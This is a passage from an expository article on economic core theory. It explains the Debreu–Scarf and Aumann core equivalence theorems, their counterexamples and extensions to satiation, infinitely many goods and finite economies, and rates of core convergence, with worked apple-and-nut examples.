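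3. Suppose some bundle y that type i prefers to x̄ᵢ costs exactly p·ωᵢ, and that p·ωᵢ is positive. A slightly scaled-down version of y is still better than x̄ᵢ, by continuity, but costs less than p·ωᵢ. This contradicts step 1, so every preferred bundle costs more than the trader can spend.

Step 3 uses the assumption of positive endowments. If a trader owns some of every good, and at least one good has a positive price, the trader's income is positive. Border does not assume positive endowments and stops after step 2 with a quasi-equilibrium, in which every preferred bundle costs at least as much as the trader's income. Starr assumes them and reaches a full competitive equilibrium.

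### Several equilibria can survive

Under the theorem, the core converges to the set of all competitive equilibria, and there may be more than one. Suppose A starts with 2 apples and about 0.772 nuts and has utility x − 1/(8y⁸), while B starts with about 0.772 apples and 2 nuts and has utility y − 1/(8x⁸), where x is apples and y is nuts. (The exact smaller endowment is 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9).) Each badly wants a moderate amount of the good they start with less of, but cares little about having more than that. Demand equals supply at three different prices.

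| Nuts per apple | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.46 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.46 |

All three outcomes stay in the core of every replica, and every other allocation eventually drops out. The continuous range of bargains therefore shrinks to three separate points, but A and B still disagree about which is best. Traders who cannot communicate would also need some way to settle on the same one.

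Debreu regarded a general requirement that equilibrium be unique as "excessively strong", although uniqueness would give a sharper prediction. Around 1970, economists replaced it with the weaker requirement that each equilibrium be isolated from the others. If traders' demands vary smoothly with prices and income, and rise without limit as some prices approach zero, almost every list of endowments produces a "regular" economy, which has only finitely many equilibria. Small changes in the endowments then move these equilibria only slightly. The exceptional lists have measure zero, so endowments drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be among them.

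### What convexity contributes

Γ is a convex hull, so it is convex whether or not preferences are, and the argument about Γ and prices doesn't rely on convex preferences. Equal treatment does require convex preferences, and without them there may be no competitive equilibrium.

Suppose there is only one type of trader, who starts with one apple and one nut and has utility x² + y². This trader prefers a lot of one good to a mixture. Two such traders could divide the goods so that the first has both apples and half a nut and the second has one and a half nuts. Their utilities are then 4.25 and 2.25, while each would have 2 alone. No other division is better for both, so this one is in the core even though it treats identical people very differently. Averaging the two bundles would give each trader one apple and one nut again, which is worse for both.

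With three such traders, there is no competitive equilibrium. If apples and nuts cost the same, each trader wants two units of a single good, and three apples and three nuts cannot be divided that way. If the prices differ, everyone wants only the cheaper good. An equilibrium exists for any even number of traders, and with 1,001 traders, equal prices leave only one without a bundle they want. In a continuum economy a single trader has no weight, and Aumann's theorem for that case does not require convex preferences.

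If preferences are convex but not strictly convex, the averaging argument still shows a weaker form of equal treatment, in which traders of the same type have the same utility in the core but not always the same bundle. *The Edgeworth Conjecture* contains an example in which traders of one type regard two goods as perfect substitutes and start with the bundle (2, 1). In a replica with an even number of copies, half of them can end up with (3, 0) and half with (1, 2), which give the same utility because both bundles contain three units.

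### Traders whose endowments are worth nothing

The theorem assumes positive endowments, although few people own some of everything, because it can fail if some traders own nothing that the others want. Suppose the apple owners have one apple each, like apples and slightly dislike nuts, with utility x − y², while the nut owners like both, with utility √x + √y. Every other condition of the theorem holds. The allocation in which nobody trades is in the core of every replica, because a coalition that includes apple owners could make them better off only by giving each of them more than one apple, and nut owners have none to offer. But there is no competitive equilibrium. Nuts must have a positive price, or the nut owners would want unlimited amounts of them, and a nut owner with any income wants some apple, which no apple owner will sell.

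The proof still produces prices of 1 for an apple and 0 for a nut. At these prices the nut owners have no income, and a quasi-equilibrium requires only that a trader with no income gets a bundle that costs nothing. Later economists looked for conditions weaker than positive endowments. The main one, called irreducibility, is that the traders cannot be split into two groups where one wants the other's goods but has nothing the other wants. The original apple and nut economy satisfies this, because each side wants what the other has.

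### Production, infinite horizons and other ways to grow

Boyd's *The Edgeworth Conjecture* includes a version of the theorem with production. Everyone has access to the same technology, described by a set Y of possible combinations of inputs and outputs, and any coalition can use it to transform its members' endowments. The technology has constant returns to scale, so doubling all inputs doubles all outputs. The proof now requires that the hull of preferred trades not intersect Y, instead of only that it exclude zero. The prices come from a surface that separates the hull from Y, and at these prices the maximum profit from production is zero.

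The proof uses constant returns twice. In the equal treatment argument, a coalition with one member of each type produces 1/r of what the whole replica produced. In the blocking argument, a coalition produces a large multiple of some small plan. With diminishing returns to scale, neither step would work as written, and there would also be profits to divide among the members. Boyd suggests restoring constant returns by treating the source of diminishing returns as an extra input, a kind of entrepreneurial factor.

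The theorem can also be used to prove that competitive equilibria exist. Under general conditions on what coalitions can achieve, the core of every replica is nonempty. Each core contains the next, so under suitable conditions on their shape some allocation belongs to all of them, and the theorem implies that this allocation is a competitive equilibrium. Boyd and Lionel McKenzie used this approach in 1993 for economies with an infinite horizon. These have infinitely many goods, and it is not obvious which kind of price system to look for. Because the approach derives prices from the core, it does not require choosing the kind in advance.

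Exact copying is a special case of economic growth. According to Lopes and Turchick, when an economy with several types grows in more general ways, the same clear-cut equivalence does not follow, but prices typically come close to supporting the core allocations.

### Traders who want nothing more

Insatiability matters most in step 1 of the budget argument, which requires a better bundle close to x̄ᵢ. A satiated trader has no better bundle anywhere and may spend less than their income, in which case someone else must spend more than theirs.

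This happens easily in matching markets, where each person can use at most one item and there is no money. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from 1979, which we restate here with offices. Three people share one window office and two inner offices. The first two value the window office at 2 and an inner office at 1. The third values the window office at 0 and an inner office at 1. Each starts with a one-third chance of the window office and a two-thirds chance of an inner one, and they can trade these chances.

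An efficient outcome gives the third person an inner office for certain. The first two start with the same chances, so they have equal incomes and must each get a 50% chance of the window office and a 50% chance of an inner one. But no prices would lead everybody to choose this outcome. If the window office is more expensive, the first two cannot afford their 50% chances of it. If inner offices are more expensive, the third person cannot afford to get one for certain. If the prices are equal, the first two would each choose the window office for certain.

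The problem is that the third person has nothing to spend their income on. Suppose the window office costs 2 and inner offices are free, so everyone's starting chances are worth 2/3. The third person takes an inner office and spends nothing, while the other two each need 1 for a one-half chance of the window office and are 1/3 short. Splitting the unspent 2/3 between the other two makes the outcome affordable. Aumann and Jacques Drèze introduced this idea in 1986 as the dividend equilibrium, in which traders may receive income beyond the value of their endowments.

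The core also needs a new definition when people can be satiated. If every member of a blocking coalition must gain, a satiated person can never join one, and the core contains too many allocations. If only one member must gain and none may lose, satiated people will join almost any coalition, and the core may be empty. In 2005, Alexander Konovalov proposed the rejective core. Some members of a coalition contribute their endowments, as usual, while others contribute the bundles that the proposed allocation gives them. The first group must gain, and the second must not lose. If every member is in the second group, at least one must gain.

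Braverman and colleagues give an example with items B, C and D. One person likes C and D equally and would get a 50% chance of each under the proposed allocation. Another values C at 2, B at 1 and D at 0. This second person starts with a 50% chance each of C and D and would end up with a 50% chance each of B and C, worth 1.5. No coalition can block the allocation using only its members' endowments. But if the first person contributes their allotted bundle and the second contributes their endowment, together they have one C and one D. The second can take C, worth 2, and the first can take D, which they like as much as their allotted bundle.

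People can be allowed to trade goods that they hold only under the allocation being challenged because, in a large enough replica, some copies of the first person could already have received their bundles while a copy of the second withdraws from the deal. Murakami and Urai (2016), in *Replica Core Limit Theorem for Economy with Satiation*, model this by combining m copies of the original traders, holding their endowments, with n copies who already hold the proposed bundles. An allocation is a dividend equilibrium exactly when it is in the core of this combined economy for every m ≥ 1 and n ≥ 0. Their proof adapts Debreu and Scarf's, with a hull that contains preferred trades from both starting points. The theorem allows satiated traders but still assumes strictly convex preferences and positive endowments, and for each good there must always be somebody who wants more of it.

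Matching markets often violate these conditions, and some have no dividend equilibrium. In another example from Braverman and colleagues, persons 1 and 2 each own half of item A and half of item B, and value A at 2 and B at 1. Person 3 owns item C but wants only B. Person 1 has no use for C, while person 2 likes it slightly more than B. The sensible trade is for person 2 to give their half of B to person 3 for half of C. Person 3 would want all of B unless B cost more than C. If B did cost more, person 2 would have money left after the swap and would want to spend it on more of A, but no more is available.

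They solve this by using more than one currency. Item A costs one unit of the first currency, B costs one unit of the second, and C is free. The first currency is worth infinitely more than the second, so savings in the second currency can't buy any of A. Person 2 takes half of C and has half a unit of the second currency left over. Person 3 receives this as a dividend and uses it to buy half of B. Braverman and colleagues prove that every matching market of this kind, with any endowments, has such an equilibrium, although some need more than two currencies.

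They also prove a counterpart of Debreu and Scarf's theorem. Among allocations that treat copies equally, those in the rejective core of every replica are exactly the multi-currency equilibria in which nobody could get an equally good bundle for less. They include equal treatment in the definition because it no longer follows from the core without strict convexity and insatiability. As before, the proof uses a separating surface to price some of the goods in the first currency. It then repeats the procedure for the remaining goods, adding a currency each time, until every good has a price or the people with no income already have their favourite free bundles.

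## What changes when the traders form a continuum?

Debreu and Scarf's theorem describes a sequence of finite economies, each of which usually has a core somewhat larger than its set of competitive equilibria. Aumann constructed a single economy, with one trader for every point on a line, in which the two sets are identical.

### Why Aumann chose a continuum

Economists had long assumed that each trader is too small to affect prices, but their models contained finitely many traders, each of whom has some effect. Aumann thought this paradoxical. His solution uses the fact that changing a function at a single point does not change its integral. If traders are points and totals are integrals, no single trader can affect a total. He compared this to fluid mechanics, which treats a fluid as continuous because nobody could solve the equations for every particle.

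HET Website's *The Continuum Economy* quotes Aumann's account of how he came to the idea of a continuum of traders. He had read a paper by John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley about voting with a few large voters and an "ocean" of small ones. He remembered it at a 1961 conference, where Scarf presented a model with infinitely many traders of a few types, one trader for each whole number. Total supply and total demand are both infinite in that model, so they are hard to compare.

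Aumann also wanted to avoid types. A replica economy describes a real market well only if there are many more traders of each type than there are types, and real people are rarely identical. Without types, core convergence is hard even to state, because allocations in economies of different sizes are lists of different lengths. In a continuum economy, every trader can be different and there is only one economy to study.

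### Coalitions as lengths and totals as averages

Each trader is a point between 0 and 1. A trader's position is only a label, so neighbours on the line need not be alike. The size of a group is its length, which is also its share of the population. The traders between 1/4 and 1/2 are a quarter of the economy, and the size of a group spread over several separate intervals is the sum of their lengths. Measure theory extends length to much more complicated sets, and the sets that have a length in this sense are called measurable. A coalition is any measurable set of traders.

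A single point has length zero, and so does any finite group. Aumann calls groups of length zero null and ignores them. A statement holds for "almost every" trader if the exceptions form a null group.

An allocation is a function x that gives trader t the bundle x(t). The integral ∫x replaces the sum over traders, and because the whole line has length 1, it equals the average bundle. If a third of the traders have one apple each and the rest have two, the integral is 5/3 apples. An allocation must satisfy ∫x = ∫ω, where ω(t) is the endowment of trader t. A coalition S of positive size blocks x if there is an allocation y such that

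∫ y = ∫ ω (both integrals over S), and each member t prefers y(t) to x(t).

Allocations that differ only for a null group are interchangeable. Giving one trader a million extra apples leaves the average unchanged, so one trader can always gain without anyone else losing. Pareto optimality therefore also needs an "almost everyone" version.

Aumann's theorem requires an atomless economy, meaning that every group of traders with positive size contains a smaller group that also has positive size. A single trader who occupied the whole interval from 1/4 to 1/2 would be an atom, so the theorem would not cover that market.

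In the apple and nut economy, suppose each trader in the first half of the line owns an apple and each of the rest owns a nut. As before, a coalition containing a share α of apple owners and a share β of nut owners blocks the split t when √(αβ) > αt + β(1 − t), but α and β no longer have to be whole numbers. For t above 1/2, the coalition blocks whenever α/β is between ((1 − t)/t)² and 1. At t = 0.51, any ratio between 0.923 and 1 works. Some coalition can therefore block every split above 1/2. Coalitions with more apple owners than nut owners can block every split below 1/2 in the same way, so only t = 1/2 stays in the core.

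### The theorem and its assumptions

Aumann's theorem is that the core of a continuum economy is the same as its set of competitive equilibrium allocations. It needs four assumptions:

- The economy as a whole has a positive amount of every good.
- Traders prefer more to less, so a bundle is better if it has more of some good and no less of any other.
- Preferences are continuous.
- For any two allocations, the traders who prefer the first form a measurable set.

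Aumann regarded the last assumption as purely technical. The others are weaker overall than Debreu and Scarf's. A trader need not own some of every good, and preferences need not be convex, complete or transitive. A trader may be unable to compare some bundles, or may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The second assumption rules out the earlier economy in which apple owners slightly disliked nuts and the core contained an allocation that no prices support.

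The equivalence theorem doesn't guarantee that the core or the set of competitive allocations contains anything. Aumann (1964), in *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, showed that a competitive equilibrium exists even without convex preferences, though for this he needed them to be complete and transitive. Karl Vind reached the equivalence theorem at almost the same time by a different method. He first circulated it in a report, *Edgeworth-Allocations in an Exchange Economy with Many Traders* (Vind, 1963).

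### How the proof works

The earlier proof that competitive equilibria lie in the core also works for a continuum. For the converse, Aumann adapted Debreu and Scarf's argument about preferred net trades. In a replica economy, if one trader would like a trade, so would all of that trader's copies. In the continuum, a trader may have no copies, so Aumann had to find enough other traders who would like the same trade.

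He considered only trades in which every quantity is a rational number. There are infinitely many, but they can be listed one after another. For each one, he took the group of traders who would prefer it to what they get under the proposed allocation. If the group was null, he removed its members. Together, the removed groups are still null because they can be listed, so almost everyone remains. Any trade on the list that appeals to a remaining trader must therefore appeal to a group of positive size.

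Suppose that some weighted average of preferred trades used less of every good than the traders supplied. By continuity, fractional trades and weights close to the original ones would do the same. Aumann could then pick a separate group of willing traders for each trade, with sizes in proportion to the weights, and the groups together would block the allocation. So a core allocation has no such average, and a dividing surface again gives prices.

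A later version of the proof, which HET Website's *Aumann's Core Equivalence Theorem* takes mainly from Hildenbrand, is shorter:

1. Give each trader a set of options, consisting of every net trade they would prefer to the proposed allocation, plus the option of not trading.
2. Choose one option for each trader and integrate to get a total. Let L be the set of all totals that such choices can produce.
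3. If the allocation is in the core, no total in L is negative in every good. Otherwise, the traders who did not choose zero would form a coalition that makes all its members better off and has goods left over.
4. L is convex, by a theorem of Lyapunov. A surface therefore separates L from the totals that are negative in every good, and this gives prices p, none of them negative, such that p·z ≥ 0 for every z in L.
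5. The lowest total cost in L is the integral of each trader's lowest cost. No trader's lowest cost is above zero, because not trading is free. Since the total can't be below zero, almost every trader's lowest cost must be exactly zero.

So almost no trader prefers a bundle that costs less than their endowment. As in the replica proof, almost everyone then spends exactly what their endowment is worth.

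We still need to show that preferred bundles cost strictly more than this. Debreu and Scarf assumed that everyone owns some of every good, but Aumann showed instead that every price is positive. Suppose apples were free and nuts were not. Some traders end up with nuts, and each of them would give up a sliver of nut for an extra apple. The trader would prefer the new bundle, and it would cost less than the trader's endowment, which step 5 rules out. With positive prices, anyone who owns anything has an income, and the earlier argument about scaling down a bundle applies.

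### Why preferences need not be convex

A group of traders can be measured in several ways, for example by its number of members, its apples and its nuts. By Lyapunov's theorem, if there are finitely many such measures and none has an atom, the lists of values that groups can have form a convex set. So every coalition has a subgroup with exactly half its members, half its apples and half its nuts.

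Suppose trader t owns one apple and 2t nuts. The traders between 0 and 1/2 own half of the apples but only a quarter of the nuts. Those between 1/4 and 3/4 own half of both. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that a group that owns half of every good exists for any finite number of goods, however irregularly the goods are distributed among the traders.

To see why L is convex, take two plans that give each trader an option, with totals F and G. By Lyapunov's theorem, some group accounts for half of F under the first plan and half of G under the second. Let this group follow the first plan and everyone else the second. The total is then halfway between F and G, and every trader still has one of their own options. No trader receives a mixture of two bundles, so the argument works even if traders dislike mixtures.

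In the earlier example, three traders who each start with one apple and one nut and have utility x² + y² had no equilibrium, because at equal prices each wants two units of a single good, with utility 4. In a continuum of such traders, half can take two apples and half can take two nuts, so the average is one of each.

We can also find the core of this economy directly. If a group of positive size had utilities below 4, it could split into equal halves, one taking all the group's apples and the other all its nuts, which would give everyone in it a utility of 4. So in the core almost everyone has a utility of at least 4, and x² + y² ≥ 4 means that x + y is at least 2. Since the average of x + y is 2, almost everyone has exactly 2 units, and the only such bundles with utility 4 are two apples or two nuts. The core therefore consists of exactly the equilibrium allocations, in which identical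 traders get different bundles but the same utility.

Finite economies have a weaker version of this property. If n traders each choose either two apples or two nuts, the average number of apples can only change in steps of 2/n, so the gaps shrink as n grows. The HET Website compares this to adding up circles with dents in different places, where the dents become smaller relative to the total.

### How large must a blocking coalition be?

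Aumann's definition allows coalitions of any positive size, but three short papers in the same 1972 issue of *Econometrica* showed that most of these coalitions are unnecessary for defining the core. Schmeidler (1972), in *A Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy*, proved that any allocation outside the core can be blocked by a coalition as small as we like. By Lyapunov's theorem, any coalition that can block an allocation with some plan has a subgroup with, say, a thousandth of its members whose trades under the same plan also balance. That subgroup can carry out the plan without the others.

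According to Evren and Hüsseinov (2008), in *Theorems on the core of an economy with infinitely many commodities*, Birgit Grodal's paper showed that the blocking coalition can be made up of a few tiny groups, each containing people with similar endowments and preferences. There never need to be more groups than goods, so two are enough in the apple and nut economy, one of apple owners and one of nut owners.

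Vind (1972), in *A Third Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy*, showed that if an allocation is outside the core, coalitions of every size short of the whole economy can block it, including ones that contain nearly everybody. A large blocking coalition can combine a small group that can make its members better off with a little left over and a representative sample of everyone else. The sample has a proportional share of all goods, so it can give its members the same bundles as the original allocation, and the leftovers make each of them slightly better off.

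At t = 0.6, for example, a coalition with two apple owners for every three nut owners can raise its total utility by about 2%, whether it contains a millionth of the traders or half of them. A coalition of all the nut owners and 98% of the apple owners, which is 99% of all traders, can also block, but it raises its total utility by only about 0.2%.

Evren and Hüsseinov conclude that all allocations outside the core can be ruled out if members of a limited number of fairly uniform groups can communicate and coordinate, so nobody has to organise a large part of the economy. They also conclude that if an allocation is outside the core, an arbitrarily large majority could do better by redistributing what they own, and they see this as a normative argument for the core.

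The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because these theorems limit a coalition's share of the population, not its number of members. Even a millionth of a continuum contains infinitely many traders. In a finite apple and nut economy, the number of traders needed to block a split rises from 27 at t = 0.51 to about 2,500 at t = 0.5001. Those 2,500 would be a tiny share of a market of a billion people, but they would still have to find each other and agree on a deal. Barman and Echenique later studied small coalitions in finite economies, where one can count members.

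### Is a continuum of people too fanciful?

Koopmans (1974), in *Is the theory of competitive equilibrium with it?*, called the continuum model a "fanciful extension" of core theory. He thought such work might remain a brilliant but unused mathematical feat, or might start a long development in which economists gradually added the real barriers to forming coalitions. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen was harsher, citing core theory in 1979 as a prime example of "empty mathematization".

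Aumann had anticipated some of this. He conceded that a shopping centre does not look continuous the way water does, but argued that a policy maker who works with figures for regions and industries does not see individual shoppers, just as a physicist does not see individual molecules. He said that where particular traders stand out, as General Motors did, neither the model nor perfect competition applies.

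This defence depends on large finite economies behaving approximately like the continuum. Debreu and Scarf's theorem shows that they do when the economy grows by exact copying of its traders, but Aumann's theorem also covers economies in which everyone is different. According to the HET Website, Aumann's theorem is a reason to look for more general limit theorems, because it shows that the core has something to converge to.

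*Nonstandard Exchange Economies* (Robinson and Brown, 1975) connects the two approaches. Nonstandard analysis extends the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones that obey the same rules of arithmetic. This let Robinson and Brown study an economy with an infinitely large whole number of traders, N, and still add up their endowments and divide by N. Each trader has a share of 1/N, which is infinitely small but not zero. They proved that the core and the competitive equilibria are equivalent in this economy, and that this implies a limit theorem for sequences of finite economies. So at least with finitely many goods, equivalence doesn't depend on treating people as points on a line.

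### When goods are as numerous as traders

Aumann's proof covers only a finite number of goods, though he remarked in 1964 that a continuum of goods would serve no useful purpose in his model, because his theorem holds for any number of goods. The mathematician Jean-François Mertens later recalled Aumann stressing that somebody should check whether equivalence depends on there being many more traders than goods.

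Equivalence still holds for some infinite lists of goods. Rustichini and Yannelis (1991), in *Edgeworth's conjecture in economies with a continuum of agents and commodities*, proved it when the possible bundles are "separable", meaning that some list of bundles, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, contains an approximation to every bundle. Their proof also needs a condition on the set of nonnegative bundles, and they gave a counterexample showing that equivalence can fail without it.

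Tourky and Yannelis (2001), in *Markets with Many More Agents than Commodities*, showed that equivalence can fail when the commodity space is not separable. Their main example has one good for every point between 0 and 1, and trader t has an extreme desire for good t. A bundle lists an amount of each good, and the squares of the amounts must have a finite sum. Each bundle can therefore contain nonzero amounts of only countably many goods, so it lacks almost all of them.

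The counterexample depends on how to add up bundles across traders. Tourky and Yannelis use the Bochner integral, the most direct extension of Aumann's integral to infinitely many goods. It works only for allocations that can be approximated by simpler ones with finitely many different bundles. Each simpler allocation involves only countably many goods (ones that can be listed as first, second, third and so on), and so does the whole sequence of approximations. Almost everyone therefore gets none of their favourite good, whatever the prices are.

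Tourky and Yannelis then describe an allocation that is not a competitive equilibrium. A coalition could improve on it only by giving good t to each trader t in some group of positive size. No permitted allocation does this, so no coalition can block it and it is in the core. When they also restrict traders to a bounded set of bundles, there is no competitive equilibrium. The example meets the usual conditions on preferences and endowments, although they had to define an unusual ordering of bundles for this and assumed the generalized continuum hypothesis, an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets.

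The coalitions fail under the Bochner integral, but under a looser definition, the Pettis integral, the same economy has many improving trades and a competitive equilibrium. However, the Pettis integral also lets traders receive goods that come from nowhere. Suppose every trader t receives one unit of good t. Only one person receives any given good, so the average amount of each good handed out is zero, and the Pettis integral counts the allocation as using up nothing even though everybody gains. The Bochner integral does not allow this.

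Greinecker and Podczeck, in *Edgeworth's conjecture and the number of agents and commodities*, found that the answer to Aumann's question depends on the choice of integral. With the Bochner integral, equivalence holds for a large class of commodity spaces exactly when there are many more agents than commodities. With another integral, in a standard model with infinitely many goods, it holds regardless of those numbers. Rustichini and Yannelis, in *What is Perfect Competition?*, concluded that the line from 0 to 1 is the wrong set of traders when there are infinitely many goods, and proposed a larger one.

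Infinitely many goods also weaken the link between the continuum and finite economies. Anderson and Zame (1997), in *Edgeworth's Conjecture with Infinitely many Commodities*, showed that the cores of large finite economies may fail to converge even when exact equivalence holds in the continuum version. They attributed this discrepancy to the requirement that allocations be measurable, which restricts the economy substantially when there are infinitely many goods. They also proved convergence in one such setting under added conditions, including that marginal utility falls to zero as consumption grows.

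With many goods, the core can stay large because each trader may have only one possible partner. In a continuum of pairs, for example, one member of each pair might own a special variety of apple and the other a special variety of nut, with each wanting only these two varieties. Everyone is negligible compared with the whole economy, but each pair can still settle on any t from 0 to 1. Larger coalitions cannot improve on this because other people own nothing the pair wants. The core is therefore as wide as in the two-person economy, although market prices would give t = 1/2 in every pair. If many people owned each variety, or if people regarded the varieties as close substitutes, traders could again replace one partner with another.

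Markets of this kind are "thin", a term that Gretsky and Ostroy (1985) used in *Thick and Thin Market Nonatomic Exchange Economies*. Ostroy and Zame (1994), in *Nonatomic Economies and the Boundaries of Perfect Competition*, constructed an economy with a continuum of traders and a continuum of differentiated goods. This economy has competitive equilibria, but individual traders can affect prices and the core is strictly larger than the set of equilibria. They also proved that when markets are physically or economically thick, individuals typically cannot affect prices and the core always equals the set of competitive equilibria.

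## How fast does the core shrink, and what holds in a finite economy?

The limit theorems do not determine how much larger the core is than the set of competitive equilibria in a market of fifty or a million people. In the apple and nut economy, a split t above 1/2 drops out of the core once the number of traders of each type exceeds t²/(2t − 1). For t = 0.505, one per cent above 1/2, this number is 25.5, so 26 traders of each type, or 52 people, are enough to keep every core split within one per cent of the market outcome. Keeping every core split within a tenth of a per cent takes 251 of each type.

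Most economies have no such formula. They may also have no types, and the answer depends on what we mean by "close to equilibrium".

### Bundles, utilities and budgets

The most direct measure is the distance in bundles, which is how much each trader's bundle differs from the one they would get in the nearest competitive equilibrium. It can't be used if the economy has no equilibrium, as with the three traders who each wanted two units of a single good.

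Another approach compares utilities after a small redistribution of income. Suppose the prices of an apple and a nut add up to 1, so that each costs 1/2. At split t, an apple owner's bundle is worth t, but the apple is worth only 1/2. If each nut owner gives t − 1/2 of income to an apple owner, the split becomes a competitive equilibrium. In the core, this transfer is at most about 1/(8r), the gap we calculated earlier. *Core allocations and small income transfers* (Anderson 2010) proves a general version. For any core allocation, there is a competitive equilibrium after small transfers that most traders find exactly as good as their core bundle. If the equilibrium only has to be approximate, all traders can be indifferent.

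The third measure needs no equilibrium for comparison. Fix some prices p and ask how far each trader is from buying the best bundle they can afford. They may spend more or less than their endowment is worth, and there may be a better bundle that costs less than the one they have. Anderson (1994), in *Convergence of the Aumann-Davis-Maschler and Geanakoplos Bargaining Sets*, adds the two errors together:

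gap of trader i = |p·(xᵢ − ωᵢ)| + |inf {p·(y − xᵢ) : i prefers y to xᵢ}|,

where inf is the lowest value that the cost difference can approach. The average of these gaps over all traders is the average competitive gap. If preferences are continuous and all prices are positive, a trader with a gap of zero has exactly what they would choose at those prices.

### Anderson's bound

*An Elementary Core Equivalence Theorem* (Anderson, 1978) gives a result about budgets that applies to any finite exchange economy. It assumes only that traders prefer having more of every good and that, if they prefer y to z, they also prefer any bundle with more of every good than y to z. It doesn't require copying traders, assuming convex preferences or taking a limit. Egbert Dierker published a closely related theorem in 1975.

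Let N be the number of goods. For each good, add up the endowments of the N people who own the most of it, and let M be the largest of these totals. Starr (2010), in *Lecture Notes for February 24, Supplement*, states the theorem as follows. For every core allocation there are prices, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

Σ |p·(xᵢ − ωᵢ)| ≤ 2M and Σ |inf {p·(y − ωᵢ) : i prefers y to xᵢ}| ≤ 2M.

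The second sum measures the cost of better bundles relative to the trader's endowment. The competitive gap measures it relative to the trader's own bundle instead. These two starting points differ by the budget error, which adds at most 2M, so the bound rises to 4M. The average competitive gap among n traders is therefore at most 6M/n.

Adding traders doesn't change M unless the newcomers own more than the people already there. In the apple and nut economy, two apple owners have two apples between them, so M is 2 and the budget errors add up to at most 4, whether there are four traders or four million. The true total at equal prices is smaller, at most about 1/4, because each of the 2r traders is off budget by at most about 1/(8r).

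The bound is weaker when there are many goods. Suppose a million people trade 100 goods and nobody owns more than 10 units of any good. Then M is at most 1,000, and the average budget error is at most 0.002. Prices add up to 1, so the average good costs 0.01 and the error could be worth a fifth of a unit of it. The theorem is informative only if traders greatly outnumber goods and no single endowment is very large.

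The bound also limits only the total error, so nearly all of it could fall on a few traders, who might be far from the bundles they would choose.

### Sending a few traders home

In Debreu and Scarf's proof, copies of each trader make it possible to form coalitions in nearly any proportion. Anderson had no copies, so he relied on a fact about adding up sets that Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman discovered.

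The sum of several sets is the set of all totals formed by adding one point from each. By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, any point in the convex hull of a sum of sets in N-dimensional space can be written as a sum of one point from each set's convex hull, with at most N of these points lying outside their own sets.

In the earlier example, 1,001 traders each want either two apples or two nuts. The one left over would have to take one of each, which is a mixture of the two options, not one of them. That trader is the only exception, and the lemma allows up to two.

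The Shapley–Folkman theorem turns this into a distance. If every set fits inside a ball of radius L, no point in the convex hull of the sum is further than L√N from the sum. The number of sets does not appear in this bound, so the dents in the sum become negligible relative to its size as we add more sets. (Starr states both results for compact sets. The sets in Anderson's proof are unbounded, but each point in a convex hull uses only finitely many points, so the lemma still applies.)

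The proof then goes as follows.

1. As in the short proof for a continuum, each trader's options are the net trades they would prefer to the core allocation, plus a trade of zero (staying at home). Let B be the sum of these sets.
2. As before, no total in B is negative in every good, because otherwise the traders who did not stay at home would block the allocation.
3. Suppose the convex hull of B contained a total below −M in every good. By the lemma, at most N traders would be making a trade that is not one of their options. Send these traders home. Nobody can give up more than their endowment, so this raises the total by at most M in each good, and the total is still negative in every good. It now belongs to B, which contradicts step 2.
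4. A dividing surface therefore separates the hull from all totals below −M in every good. This gives prices p such that p·z ≥ −M for every z in B.
5. The lowest cost in B is the sum of each trader's lowest cost. Each of these is zero or less, because staying at home is free, so the amounts by which they fall below zero add up to at most M.
6. There are preferred bundles as close as we like to each trader's own bundle. The total by which some traders underspend is thus at most M. Since the core allocation uses up exactly the total endowment, the total overspending equals the total underspending. Together they are at most 2M.

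Lyapunov's theorem made the set of totals exactly convex in the continuum. The set is only approximately convex in a finite economy, and M accounts for the error in that approximation. The set would not be convex even if every trader had convex preferences, because each trader must either join the coalition or stay out.

### Rates of convergence when preferences are smooth

Anderson's theorem does not imply that core bundles are near equilibrium bundles. Debreu (2013), *The rate of convergence of the core of an economy*, a reprint of Gérard Debreu's 1975 paper, proves a result about bundles for replica economies with any number of goods and types. It requires smooth preferences, meaning roughly that indifference surfaces have no corners and their curvature changes without jumps. The distance between the core and the set of competitive equilibria then shrinks at least as fast as the inverse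 of the number of traders, except for a set of endowments that has measure zero. Shapley and Martin Shubik had found this rate in an example in 1969, and the apple and nut economy has it too.

The rate follows from the earlier argument about excluding an overpaid trader. The others save the overpayment but must adjust their bundles to make up for the lost trade. If they all share the adjustment, each person's bundle changes in proportion to 1/r. With smooth preferences, the loss from a small adjustment of this kind is proportional to its square, so each person loses on the order of 1/r² and the group loses on the order of 1/r. The coalition can block whenever the overpayment exceeds this loss. In the apple and nut economy with both prices set at 1, the overpayment is 2t − 1 and the loss is about 1/(4r), which again puts the edge of the core about 1/(8r) from 1/2.

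Birgit Grodal's *The rate of convergence of the core for a purely competitive sequence of economies* (1975) extended the analysis beyond replicas to purely competitive sequences, in which the number of traders grows and the mix of preferences and endowments approaches a fixed distribution, so no two traders need be alike. Cheng (1981), in *What is the Normal Rate of Convergence of the Core?*, proved that in large regular economies with smooth preferences, core and competitive allocations approach each other at the rate 1/m, where m is the number of traders. The result also requires that the economy cannot be broken up into separate parts. Cheng considered 1/m the normal rate if this condition is harmless, but not if indifference surfaces can have kinks.

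The competitive gap can shrink faster than the distance in bundles. Anderson's 1987 paper on "quadratic core convergence" showed that, with smooth preferences, the average gap falls like 1/n² at the prices that minimize it. Without smoothness, his 1978 theorem guarantees only 1/n. The apple and nut economy shows where the extra factor of 1/n comes from. If an apple costs p and a nut costs 1 − p, every trader is off budget by |t − p|. At the equilibrium price p = 1/2, nobody can find a better bundle for less, so the average gap is t − 1/2. At p = t everyone is exactly on budget, and the only remaining gap is what traders could save by adjusting their bundles while keeping the same utility, which is about (t − 1/2)² per trader.

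| Traders of each type (r) | Largest distance of a core split from 1/2 | Average gap at equilibrium prices | Average gap at the best prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.0074 |
| 10 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 0.00017 |
| 100 | 0.00126 | 0.00126 | 0.0000016 |

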